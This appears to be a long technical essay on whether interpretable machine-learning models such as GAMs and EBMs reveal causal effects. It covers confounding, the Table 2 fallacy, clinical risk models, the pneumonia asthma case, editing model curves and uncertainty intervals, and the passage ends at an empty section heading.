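| Inputs | Weight on X | Share of the variance in Y explained |
|---|---|---|
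| X | 0.50 | 25% |
| X and W | 0.33 | 33% |
| X and Z | 0 | 50% |

A reader can see every weight in all three models but can't tell from them that the models without Z are misleading about causes. A GAM would not help if the variables are normally distributed, because its curve for X would be the same straight line. The mistake shows up only when somebody intervenes. If a regulator sets ice cream sales at random, with the same spread as before, the mean squared error of the one-input model rises from 1.5 to 2.5, which is worse than the error of 2 from predicting the average number of drownings every day.

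### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often describe their patients in Table 1 and list the coefficients of a regression in Table 2. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, describe the error of reading all of those coefficients as the same kind of effect. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke within ten years. Age and smoking may influence both infection and stroke, so the model includes all three:

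log odds of stroke = b₀ + b₁ · HIV + b₂ · smoking + b₃ · age

If age and smoking are the only confounders, b₁ is the total effect of HIV. In this example smoking also makes HIV infection more likely, and the model compares people with the same HIV status, so b₂ leaves out the part of smoking's total effect that passes through HIV. For the same reason, b₃ leaves out the effects of age that pass through smoking or HIV.

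If an unmeasured factor U also influences smoking and stroke, the estimate for HIV is still correct, because U is linked to HIV only through smoking, which the model holds fixed. The coefficient for smoking is wrong, because it now mixes the effect of smoking with that of U. The coefficient for age is wrong too. Age and U both influence smoking, so among people who smoke equally, those whose age makes smoking less likely will tend to have more of U. The coefficient for age therefore includes part of U's effect on stroke. Epidemiologists call this collider bias, because smoking is a collider, a variable that two others influence. The researchers cannot solve this by dropping smoking from the model, because smoking would then confound the estimate for HIV.

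A model adjusts each input for all the others it includes, which may be right for estimating one input's effect but wrong for another's. *Reflection on modern methods*, a guide to regression for epidemiologists, concludes that estimating the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, advises against even reporting the coefficients of adjustment variables. An EBM with twelve inputs displays twelve curves from one model, and a reader could mistake any of them for a causal effect.

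Overlapping inputs cause a related problem. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* considers models that include several measures of a person's social position. Reading each coefficient as the effect of what is unique to that measure leaves whatever the measures share without a coefficient, so the shared part seems to have no effect. The ice cream example is an extreme case, because what is unique to X and W is noise that has no effect on Y. The two weights of 1/3 come entirely from the heat that both X and W reflect.

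The fallacy is still common. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, criticise studies that fit one model to many variables and then call some of them "protective". A reader told that low education is a risk factor for poor diabetes control may conclude that education programmes would improve control, though income or access to care might explain the association. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo would still keep such studies. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, lists of associated factors helped doctors identify who was likely to become severely ill, and such lists can suggest what to test next.

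### What the error costs in treatment decisions

Doctors increasingly use risk models to choose treatments, where a causal mistake can harm a patient. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of PREDICT, a set of equations for cardiovascular risk based on over 400,000 patients in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes, takes blood pressure drugs and has a systolic pressure of 120, the equations predict a five-year risk of 11%. If her doctor changes only the entry for the drugs, from yes to no, the predicted risk falls to 8%, but she should not stop taking them. The equations predict a higher risk for people on these drugs because they have often had high blood pressure in the past, which raises their risk and which the equations leave out.

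In another case, a model based on the records of more than 17 million British adults estimated a lower risk of death from covid-19 for smokers than for non-smokers. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, and this probably hid part of smoking's harm. The researchers who built the model warned against interpreting its results causally, but policy-makers at first thought smoking was protective, and France almost excluded smokers from its measures to shield vulnerable people.

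Leaving treatment out of the model doesn't solve the problem. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, ignores the statins that patients began to take during the study. Someone may therefore get a low score because similar people started treatment during the study, so a low score doesn't guarantee that their risk would be low without treatment. A well-known pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk for the same reason.

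These models are regressions with visible coefficients. A doctor who saw that blood pressure drugs appear to raise the risk of heart disease would probably suspect confounding, but the smoking result was also odd, and officials nearly acted on it. Van Geloven and colleagues observe that black boxes carry less risk of being misread this way because they have no coefficients, though measures of variable importance reintroduce the risk. The predictions have the same biases whether or not anyone can read the model.

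### A simulated subscription business

The true effects are rarely known in real data, so Microsoft researchers simulated data with known effects. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues generated 10,000 customers of a subscription service and trained XGBoost to predict who would renew. The model received eight inputs, but not two other variables that also affect renewal: how much each customer needs the product and how many bugs they run into. The researchers then applied SHAP, a post hoc method that divides each prediction among the inputs.

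XGBoost is usually a black box, but each tree in this model had only two levels. The model therefore adds up terms that involve at most two inputs each, so one could rewrite it as a GA2M, a readable model that would make the same mistakes shown in the table.

| Input | Pattern in the model | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None from reporting; running into bugs lowers renewal | Customers who need the product report more bugs and also renew more |
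| Discount | Larger discount, fewer renewals | Slightly positive | Sales staff give larger discounts to customers who need the product less |
| Advertising spend | More spending, more renewals | None | Usage and recent upgrades drive both advertising and renewal |
| Sales calls | Positive, but too small | Positive | Calls work partly through customer interactions, a separate input |
| State of the economy | Positive | Positive, about the same size | No difference: the economy varies independently of the other inputs |

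The advertising result is the most dangerous because it is plausible. A manager would not add bugs to increase renewals, and the pattern for discounts is strange enough that a manager would question it. But managers expect advertising to increase renewals, so the company might spend more on it and discover the mistake only when renewals did not rise. The model relied on advertising because it summarises several real causes in one number and XGBoost penalises complexity. This counts against the tendency reading, on which interpretable models are more often right about causes, because the preference for few inputs that makes a model readable can also lead it to replace several causes with one proxy.

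Dillon and colleagues then tried double machine learning, a method designed for causal questions. It trains one model to predict advertising spend from the other inputs and another to predict renewal from those same inputs, then checks whether the unexplained parts of advertising and renewal are related. It correctly found no evidence that advertising affects renewal (p = 0.85). It failed for discounts, estimating a large negative effect when the true effect is positive, because it could not adjust for a need that nobody had measured. The linear version behaves the same way in the ice cream example, giving X an effect of 0 if Z is among the inputs and 1/3 if only W is. When a confounder is unmeasured, the company needs an experiment, or at least some accidental randomness in who gets a discount.

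### When accuracy and causality conflict

The most accurate model may rely on features that do not cause the outcome. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a short history of the field by Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), gives an example. Today's weather causes tomorrow's weather, but an analyst may only know whether the ground is wet. Wet ground helps to predict tomorrow's rain because it carries information about today's weather. Removing it because it is not a cause would make the predictions worse, but if the analyst keeps it, its coefficient cannot be interpreted causally.

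Adding an input can make a correct coefficient wrong. Suppose X and Y are unrelated and C = X + Y + noise, where X, Y and the noise each have a variance of 1. A model of Y with X as its only input correctly gives X a weight of 0, but it explains none of the variance in Y. Adding C lets the model explain half of the variance, so an analyst who chooses inputs by accuracy will include it, but X then gets a weight of −1/2 even though it has no effect on Y.

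*Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) found the same conflict in one of its examples. A model without causal constraints had lower error than a constrained one on data like its training data, but higher error once the correlations among the inputs had changed. Ordinary cross-validation cannot detect this weakness because it tests a model on held-out parts of the same dataset, as *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* (2023) points out.

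One argument for simpler models is that they might be closer to the true causal effects. *Causal Regularization* (2019) suggests that analysts who want causal models should penalise large coefficients more heavily than prediction requires. This clearly helps in the ice cream example, because any shrinkage moves the weight on X from 0.5 towards the correct value of 0. But the same penalty would also shrink the estimate of a real effect, and *Causal Regularization* explicitly denies that heavier penalties solve the hard problems of causal inference. The argument also does not favour readable models in particular, since an analyst can penalise a neural network just as heavily.

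### When does a curve show a causal effect?

The conditions for a causal reading are well known, and they are the same for readable models and black boxes. Take any model f with an input x₁ and other inputs x₂. Its partial dependence on x₁ is the average prediction when one sets x₁ to the same value for everybody and leaves the other inputs as they are:

PD(x₁) = Σ f(x₁, x₂) · P(x₂), summed over the values of x₂.

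Slides from the University of Cambridge, which credit a 2021 paper by Zhao and Hastie, show that this coincides with the formula for confounder adjustment, the one that gave the true effect of the flu vaccine. In an additive model the partial dependence is simply the model's own curve, up to a constant, as *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes. So a GAM's curve shows a causal effect, on the scale on which the model adds, if the following hold:

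- The other inputs account for every common cause of x₁ and the outcome, so that no confounder remains hidden.
- None of the other inputs is a consequence of x₁, as respiratory disease is of smoking.
- The way people entered the dataset has not created an association. van Geloven and colleagues describe a covid-19 app that might attract both inactive people and infected people. Among its users, exercise would then seem to go with infection.
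- The data contain enough cases at each value of x₁ for every kind of person, and the model has fitted them well.

An analyst needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, to check most of this. Pearl's back-door criterion requires that the adjustment variables include no consequence of x₁ and block every path from x₁ to the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into x₁. The graph has to be correct, and it comes mostly from knowledge of the subject.

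Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, prove that under four assumptions, changing an input changes a model's average prediction if and only if that input is a direct cause of the outcome. The assumptions are that there are no hidden variables, no input is a consequence of the outcome, the data show exactly the dependencies that the causal graph implies, and the model has learned the probabilities in the data precisely. The theorem covers any model, readable or not. It can fail when a variable is hidden, as in the ice cream example, where X and W both change the prediction when Z is missing, though neither causes anything. If a cause is hidden and no input stands in for it, the team rules out a causal interpretation.

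Post hoc explanations need the same assumptions. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that divide a prediction among its inputs. They write that researchers rarely state the assumptions that would make the results causal, and that these assumptions hold even more rarely.

### Interpretable models with and without a causal graph

Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, compared readable models and black boxes with and without a causal graph. He simulated production batches in a factory, each with a size, material properties, productivity, number of workers and energy use. Batch size and productivity directly affect energy use. The number of workers has no direct effect, but it is correlated with energy use because batch size influences both.

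He trained six algorithms in two ways on 8,000 batches. The ordinary version predicted energy use from all the other variables. The graph version had a separate model for each variable that has causes, with only that variable's direct causes as inputs. He then tested both versions on 8,000 new batches and asked how much energy the factory would use if every batch had a size of 300. For the ordinary models, he set the size column to 300 and left everything else unchanged. For the graph version, he passed the new size from model to model along the arrows. The errors below are the sum of absolute errors as a percentage of the sum of true values.

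| Algorithm | Prediction, no graph | Prediction, with graph | What-if, no graph | What-if, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression | 0.75 | 0.14 | 42.35 | 0.34 |
| GAM | 0.22 | 0.15 | 10.22 | 0.41 |
| Linear regression | 0.74 | 9.50 | 41.47 | 6.19 |
| Neural network | 2.01 | 12.64 | 42.26 | 0.60 |
| Random forest | 7.81 | 7.64 | 8.66 | 0.68 |
| XGBoost | 3.43 | 3.55 | 11.50 | 0.74 |

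Without the graph, every model gave considerable weight to the number of workers. Symbolic regression produced a formula short enough for a manager to memorise, with predictions off by less than 1%. The formula contained productivity and the number of workers but not batch size, so setting the batch size to 300 could not change its output. Its error on that what-if question was 42%, the worst of all the models. The GAM fitted elaborate curves for workers and materials, neither of which directly affects energy use.

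With the graph, symbolic regression recovered nearly all the terms of the true equation, though with different coefficients, and the two flexible readable models answered the what-if question best. The comparison favors symbolic regression, because Zapata Gonzalez generated the data with sines and logarithms and let the search use both. The graph mattered far more than readability, since every algorithm did better on the what-if question with the graph than any algorithm did without it.

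His second experiment used four benchmark datasets with four or nine variables each, and its results are much less encouraging. On ordinary prediction, the GAM without the graph was best, with an error of 24.3%. The graph changed the error by less than one percentage point for nearly every algorithm, so an analyst choosing by test accuracy would have had no reason to use it. On the what-if questions, the graph reduced every algorithm's error by at least six points, from 112–116% to 104–109%. Even so, every algorithm did worse than always answering zero, which would give an error of exactly 100%. This hardly supports Zapata Gonzalez's description of the what-if analysis as reliable. Readability gave no advantage here either, since a neural network with the graph had the lowest error, just ahead of XGBoost and the GAM.

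In both experiments the models received the true causal graph. Nobody has this in practice, and Zapata Gonzalez acknowledges that he did not test what happens when the graph is wrong.

### Do readable models make causal assumptions easier to dispute?

Zapata Gonzalez also makes the strongest argument for readable models in causal questions. He accepts that nobody can confirm a causal graph is exactly right, but argues that every decision relies on causal assumptions, which remain implicit in the minds of developers and managers if there is no graph. A graph with a formula or curve for each variable writes these assumptions down so that other people can object to them. For example, an engineer who saw an arrow from the number of workers to energy use could say that the machines draw the same power however many workers there are. This is a form of the checking reading, in which the model may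 be wrong about causes but people can find out where.

The argument is strong because wrong assumptions can be harmful and data alone often cannot reveal them. In *Causal Inference for High-Stakes Decisions*, a thesis that Rudin co-supervised, Parikh (2023) warns that causal studies often depend on strong assumptions that may be unrealistic when the stakes are high, and that incorrect assumptions frequently lead to damaging decisions.

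But much of the benefit comes from the graph, not the readable model. Zapata Gonzalez attached the same graph to neural networks and boosted trees, and the engineer could dispute the arrow without seeing an equation. Cheng, Xu and colleagues likewise imagine experts choosing between two equally accurate black boxes by checking which inputs change each one's predictions. A readable equation also shows the shape of each effect. If a curve showed energy use falling as batches grew, the engineer could object to the curve even though the arrow was correct.

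Readability can also make causal estimates worse. Westreich and Greenland warn that wanting simple coefficients may discourage researchers from using flexible models. If the risk of stroke rises slowly until 60 and steeply afterwards, a straight line for age removes only part of the confounding by age, which leaves the estimate for HIV biased. GAMs reduce this problem because they can fit curves. Double machine learning avoids it by using black-box models to adjust for the confounders, and it reports the effect of interest as a single number. A critic of that number mostly needs to see the list of confounders rather than the models that adjusted for them.

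Zapata Gonzalez did not involve any experts in his evaluation, so it did not test whether experts raise better objections when they receive readable causal models.

### Robust agents must learn causal models

Causality is also linked to reliability in a way that doesn't involve interpretability. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. An agent here is anything that makes a decision from what it observes to maximise some expected utility, so a classifier counts. Its regret is the utility it loses compared with the best possible decision rule. The changes are interventions on the environment's variables, such as fixing a variable's value or adding a constant to it, and random mixtures of such interventions. The agent is told which change has occurred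 but cannot retrain.

According to the theorem, if the agent's regret is at most δ under all such changes, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model from its decisions alone. The reconstructed model includes the variables that influence the utility, even ones the agent never observes, along with the arrows between them and the probabilities. Its error is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ for small δ. The result holds for almost all environments, except some with finely tuned probabilities. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under these changes.

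The proof works by finding the points at which the agent switches its bet. Suppose an agent bets on whether Y is 1 or 0 and wins a point if it is right. An experimenter sets X to 1 and tells the agent that, with probability q, she will also force Y to be 0. A perfect agent bets on 1 as long as (1 − q) · P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is above 0.5. If it switches to 0 at q = 37.5%, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 80%. If she sets X to 0 and the agent switches at q = 20%, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) must be 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. She now knows from the bets alone that setting X to 1 instead of 0 raises the chance that Y is 1 by 17.5 percentage points.

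Richens and Everitt illustrate the result with a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where everyone has received a new treatment. To keep judging risk well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge to do this, whatever its architecture. A readable risk score based only on associations would fail on some wards.

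The agent has "learned" a causal model only in the sense that its decisions contain the same information as one. A neural network need not contain anything that a person would recognise as a causal model. Richens and Everitt still conclude that one could extract an interpretable causal model from any sufficiently robust system. This reverses the usual claim that interpretability leads to reliability, because the interpretable model would come from a system that was already reliable.

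The theorem requires the agent to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. A model that has worked in three other hospitals has met only a tiny part of that condition. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to have learned some causal knowledge, but less of it. Their proof also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which is reasonable when a model only makes predictions but not when it chooses treatments. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that extends the result to decisions that do affect the environment.

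The theorem also limits what training can achieve. In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a classifier learns from unlimited data on X and Y, where Y causes X. The same data could have arisen if X caused Y, but the correct predictions after an intervention would be different. No algorithm can guarantee good predictions in both cases from these data alone, whether it trains an EBM or a neural network. Such a guarantee requires an experiment, data from the changed environment or a causal assumption.

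## Can experts find a model's mistakes by reading it?

Data alone cannot show which of a model's patterns are causal, so this requires outside knowledge. One interpretation of the claim that interpretable models do better on causality is that an expert with this knowledge can read the model and recognise patterns that cannot be right. In the best-known case, from the 1990s, a model of pneumonia deaths associated asthma with a lower risk of dying.

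### The asthma rule

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, to identify those who could safely stay at home. It used records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Clinicians chose 46 inputs, including age, blood tests and asthma. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients, tested them on the other 4,352, and counted the deaths among the patients each model rated safest. When a model picked out about 30% of patients as survivors, fewer than 1.5% of those patients died. Across the range studied, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

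All of these patients had been in hospital. To use the models to decide whom to admit, the researchers had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption and said the models would need testing as decision aids.

One of the eight methods learned if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how it worked on the same data. One program generated many plausible rules, such as "low risk" for patients under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood. A second program chose among the rules, counting a patient who died but was labeled low-risk as an error up to 80 times worse than a survivor labeled high-risk.

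*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the method learned from one of the project's datasets that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because doctors considered these patients at high risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home, without the intensive care that had been saving them.

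The neural networks were the most accurate models, but the team judged them too risky for patients and used logistic regression instead. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but anyone could find its asthma weight and change it. The team also knew how to correct a network for asthma, for example by retraining it without asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need correcting. If pregnant women also received especially intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

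Caruana took part in the events, but this account dates from about twenty years later. The 1995 and 1997 papers list asthma among the inputs but do not mention the rule. The rule may have been hard to find, since the rule-based models in the 1997 comparison contained 90 to 427 rules each.

Caruana and colleagues illustrate how much accuracy is lost by choosing logistic regression, which had an AUC of 0.77, over a neural network, which had 0.86. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the bad outcome than to one who does not, so guessing scores 0.5. These scores match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which studied a different group of 2,287 patients and predicted severe complications and certain intensive care admissions as well as deaths. The paper's full results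 suggest that a readable model can lose much less accuracy. A set of 35 rules scored 0.851 against the network's 0.863, and the difference was not statistically significant. Logistic regression scored 0.829 with only half the training data, and the researchers suspect that its method of choosing inputs caused the drop to 0.77 with more data.

The 2005 paper estimates that following the network's advice could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States. This assumes that patients the network would send home would do as well there as they actually did, though 132 of those 394 test patients had been in hospital. The general weakness of such data was therefore in print before and after the asthma episode. Reading the rule also identified a particular group of patients who would be in danger.

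### Editing a curve

Caruana and colleagues later trained a GA2M, an early form of the EBM made of boosted trees, on the same 14,199 patients. It had 46 single-input terms and 10 heat maps for pairs of inputs. They also trained models on a newer dataset of almost 300,000 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The table gives the AUC of each model.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
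|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The GA2M did as well as the black boxes in this comparison. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract on this work, the new GAM was also as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s. With this method, the original team would not have had to choose between accuracy and readability.

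The GA2M learned the asthma pattern too. Its asthma plot has one value for patients with asthma and one for everyone else, and the value for asthma is negative, which lowers the predicted risk. As a made-up example, suppose that value is −0.3 and the rest of a patient's terms add up to log odds of −2.2, so the model predicts a 7.6% risk of death. An expert can set the asthma term to zero, which raises the prediction to 10.0%, or change it to +0.3, which raises it to 13.0%.

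The data can't be used to determine which of these numbers is right, because the records include no asthma patients who stayed at home. A test set can't confirm the edit either, because the asthma patients in it received the same intensive care. The edited model will predict too many deaths among them and will probably score slightly worse, so the expert has to trust medical knowledge over measured accuracy. Caruana and colleagues explain how to make this repair but did not test an edited model on patients.

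Caruana says the original model is good for health insurers, who want to know which patients will die under the usual care, but that hospitals should repair it before using it for admissions. He also insists on keeping the troublesome asthma input in the model. If a team deleted it and retrained the model, related inputs such as wheezing or chronic lung disease could absorb part of its effect, where a reader would find it harder to recognise.

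### What readers miss and what they might wrongly remove

In the GA2M, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier or more intensive care, and say the 1990s team had not recognised these patterns. That team had readable rules and a readable regression, and was already alert to the problem because of asthma. This is good evidence that experts can read a model, find one dangerous pattern and miss others like it.

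Experts notice what looks wrong to them, so they would probably miss a plausible-looking error like the false effect of advertising in the simulated subscription business. They may also remove patterns that are surprising but sound, and if sound patterns often look strange, these deletions can make the model worse. As an invented example, suppose that 5 of a model's 56 terms are misleading and 2 of those look odd, while 5 of the 51 sound terms also look odd. An expert who deletes every odd-looking term will remove 2 misleading terms and 5 sound ones, and leave 3 misleading terms in the model.

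Caruana and colleagues do not describe any expert deleting a sound pattern, but such a mistake would be hard to detect. Removing a pattern that helps prediction lowers the test score whether the pattern is misleading or sound, so the score cannot be used to tell a good edit from a bad one.

The chest pain term shows how such a mistake could happen. The 2015 paper calls the input "history of chest pain", which suggests heart trouble, and a doctor might well suppose that heart patients get extra care. The 1997 paper lists pleuritic chest pain instead among its patient-history inputs. The other 16 inputs in that list match those in the 2015 paper, so this is probably the same column. Pleuritic pain is a sharp pain on breathing in, which pneumonia itself can cause. Patients who have it may differ from the rest in their kind of pneumonia or in how soon they notice they are ill. Some of these differences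 would be good reasons to keep the term, and an expert who saw only the newer label might not think of them. Caruana and colleagues sensibly recommended further investigation before any repair.

The age curve raises a similar difficulty. The risk is flat up to age 50, rises slowly until 66 and then quickly, with small jumps at 67 and 86, and falls above 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The jump at 86 might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an accident of fitting. The fall above 100 is probably an accident too, though they mention that people who live that long may be unusually hardy. These explanations are all plausible, but an expert could probably have explained a fall at 67 as well, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the curve is right.

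Reading a model works better for finding flaws in the data. The GA2M's curve for heart rate had an unusual shape, so Caruana and colleagues looked at the records. They found that 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero and nobody had one between 40 and 120, because the database used zero for every value that was normal or missing. Cooper and colleagues had explained this in a note to a table in a 1997 paper. Caruana was also an author of that paper, yet in 2015 he and his colleagues called it a surprising aspect of the data, which suggests that people notice a strange curve more readily than a note to a table.

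*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) tested whether explanations contain enough information to reveal such a fault. The researchers trained an algorithm to detect a fault in how a dataset handled missing values, using either GAM explanations or the post hoc method SHAP. Both kinds of explanation contained the necessary information, but the algorithm became less accurate when it was given ten or fewer cases. A doctor who sees explanations only for the patients in front of her is therefore unlikely to find such a fault. A GAM's curve is more helpful because it covers all the cases at once.

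Large models are also hard to check by reading. The model of returns to hospital had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. Rather than examine them all, Caruana and colleagues discussed the six terms that contributed most to the risk of each of three patients. This is a reasonable way to explain a prediction, but it would reveal a fault like the asthma pattern only if the fault affected one of those patients. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2017 tutorial by Been Kim and Finale Doshi-Velez, retells the asthma story and concludes that interpretability is not the same as safety but can help expose safety issues.

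### Equally accurate models that disagree

An expert usually reads only one model, although other models in the Rashomon set would predict about as well. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang and colleagues found that GAM algorithms with the same accuracy can learn different and even contradictory curves from the same data, so the choice of algorithm partly determines what the expert sees. Algorithms that relied on only a few inputs could miss real patterns and treat small groups of people unfairly. Chang and colleagues judged tree-based GAMs, such as the EBM, the most trustworthy because they best balanced accuracy, sparsity and fidelity to the data.

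Correlated inputs are one important cause of such disagreement. Take two blood measurements, x₁ and x₂, that both reflect how well the kidneys work. Each has variance 1, and their correlation ρ is 0.98. Suppose that the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise with a variance of 4. If a model moves an amount t of weight from x₂ to x₁, its mean squared error rises by only

2t²(1 − ρ)

because the two measurements nearly always rise and fall together.

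| Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Mean squared error | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.00 | Both measurements raise the outcome |
| 2 | 0 | 4.04 | Only the first one matters |
| 3 | −1 | 4.16 | The second one lowers the outcome |

With a few hundred patients, nobody could tell from the errors which model is best. An algorithm that favours few inputs will tend to produce the second. An EBM will tend to give the two measurements similar shares because it trains on one input at a time, which Nori and colleagues say reduces the effect of correlated inputs. Similar shares happen to be right here, but an EBM would also tend to give them if x₁ alone mattered, at least until it had trained long enough to separate the two measurements.

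Editing is risky here. A doctor who knows that x₂ cannot be protective might set its weight in the third model to zero, but the error would rise from 4.16 to 5.08, because the weight of −1 was compensating for the excessive weight on x₁. Caruana and colleagues point out that a term can be removed from their models without biasing the average prediction, since each term averages zero over the training patients. In this example, individual predictions would still get worse. The doctor was right about the kidneys, but should have retrained the model under a constraint instead of deleting one term.

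Pair terms add more ambiguity. Charran R and Das Mahapatra (2023), in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance*, warn that EBMs can show false interactions when some inputs are redundant, and that a single input can dominate all the pair terms. They propose selecting inputs carefully before training. This makes the model simpler, but in the kidney example it would produce the second row of the table, where a real effect has disappeared.

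Even a single GA2M can be graphed in more than one way. Caruana notes that part of an effect can move from the curve for age to a heat map for age and cancer without changing any prediction, just as 10x equals both 5x + 5x and 100x − 90x. His algorithm puts as much of each effect as it can into the curves for single variables. A reader who does not know this convention could misjudge how much age matters.

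### Are the curves too irregular to check?

In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that many additive models are interpretable in name only. In his view, the curves and heat maps of EBMs have so many irregular contours and sharp local changes that practitioners cannot meaningfully compare them with what they know. He proposes a model in which every term is a single smooth hill or valley over two inputs. Each term has a centre, a height, an angle and four widths, which allow one side to be steeper than the other.

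His example is a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic, using three terms. The first raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class, the second lowers it for adults in third class, and the third raises it for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, the terms and the constant add up to log odds of −1.92, or about a 13% chance of survival. Anyone who knows the history can quickly check the first two terms.

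Koike tested the model with 15 terms on six datasets and made few adjustments to the competing methods. It was roughly as accurate as an EBM without pair terms, and far better on bicycle rentals, where interactions matter. An EBM with pair terms beat it on five of the six datasets. On bicycle rentals, that EBM had an error of 49.4 and Koike's model 66.0, so the simpler shapes increased the error by a third. On the sixth dataset, the Titanic data, Koike's model was slightly ahead, but by much less than the variation between test splits.

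The complaint is fair, but smooth curves can make a model harder to check as well as less accurate. Caruana and colleagues also fitted traditional smooth curves to the pneumonia data and found that they missed detail. Caruana later observed that smoothing the age curve removed the suspicious fall above 100, which hid the problem without solving it. A curve limited to a single hill could not have shown the gap in the heart rates either. Irregular curves contain both noise and evidence of faults, and smoothing may remove both.

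Koike did not test whether anyone finds more mistakes with his model. The model also does not avoid the problem of disagreement. Training depends heavily on the random starting point, so he runs it ten times and keeps the version that fits the training data best. He leaves how terms with correlated inputs affect each other to future work.

### How uncertain is a curve?

Modelers can also keep irregular curves and show which details could be due to chance. Caruana and colleagues retrained their pneumonia model on 100 random resamples of the patients and drew error bars from the variation. The bars were fairly narrow around age 67 and wider from 86 on, so the jump at 67 is more likely to be real than the one at 86. But this procedure is slow, and the researchers warn that it tends to understate the uncertainty.

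Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, found a way to calculate the uncertainty without retraining. An ordinary EBM adds up its trees. They use a moving average of trees instead, and prove that training then converges to a well-understood estimator called kernel ridge regression. As *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression* (2025) explains for boosting in general, an estimate of this type is a weighted sum of the training outcomes:

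f̂(x) = r₁(x)y₁ + r₂(x)y₂ + … + rₙ(x)yₙ

The weights r depend on the inputs. If the noise in each outcome is independent with variance σ², the variance of the estimate is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. An approximate 95% interval then extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. Fang and colleagues construct such intervals for every curve, in time that does not grow with the number of data points. An earlier version of the averaging method recovered at most half of each effect, and the goal of the 2025 paper was to improve on this.

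Fang and colleagues also prove that the squared error of their model shrinks in proportion to p·n^(−2/3), where p is the number of inputs and n the number of cases. With eight times as many cases, the error falls to a quarter. A model with 12 inputs and no additive structure could need over 16,000 times as many cases to reduce its error as much. Additive models therefore have a statistical advantage, as long as the true relationship is close to additive.

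Intervals would help an expert ignore meaningless wiggles, which answers part of Koike's complaint, but they would not have exposed the asthma pattern. Caruana and colleagues list overfitting, correlated inputs, interactions, unmeasured variables and real effects as possible reasons for a curve's details, and an interval mainly guards against overfitting. The link between asthma and survival was really present in the records, so more patients would only have narrowed the interval around a value below zero.

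## Do interpretable models hold up better when the data change?

The asthma pattern would have become dangerous only when a hospital acted on it and so changed its patients' care. Most models eventually run on data that differ from their training data, and supporters of interpretable models often expect those models to perform better when this happens.

Researchers test this in three ways. Suppose a model estimates the prices of flats in one city from their listings and photographs.

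- Inputs can come from an unseen region. The city starts to build large flats far from the centre, a combination missing from the training data. Size and distance affect prices as before, but the model has to fill a gap.
- A spurious correlation can break. In the training data, flats with balconies were usually renovated too, and the listings did not mention renovation. Then developers add balconies to unrenovated flats, and a balcony no longer predicts a high price.
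- Somebody can make small adversarial changes. A seller alters a few pixels in a photograph, too slightly for a buyer to notice, and picks the alteration that raises the estimate most.

In each test, researchers can report how much accuracy a model loses when the data change or how accurate it still is afterwards, and the choice matters. A model that always predicts the average price may lose almost no accuracy, but only because it was inaccurate to begin with.

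### Inputs from unseen regions

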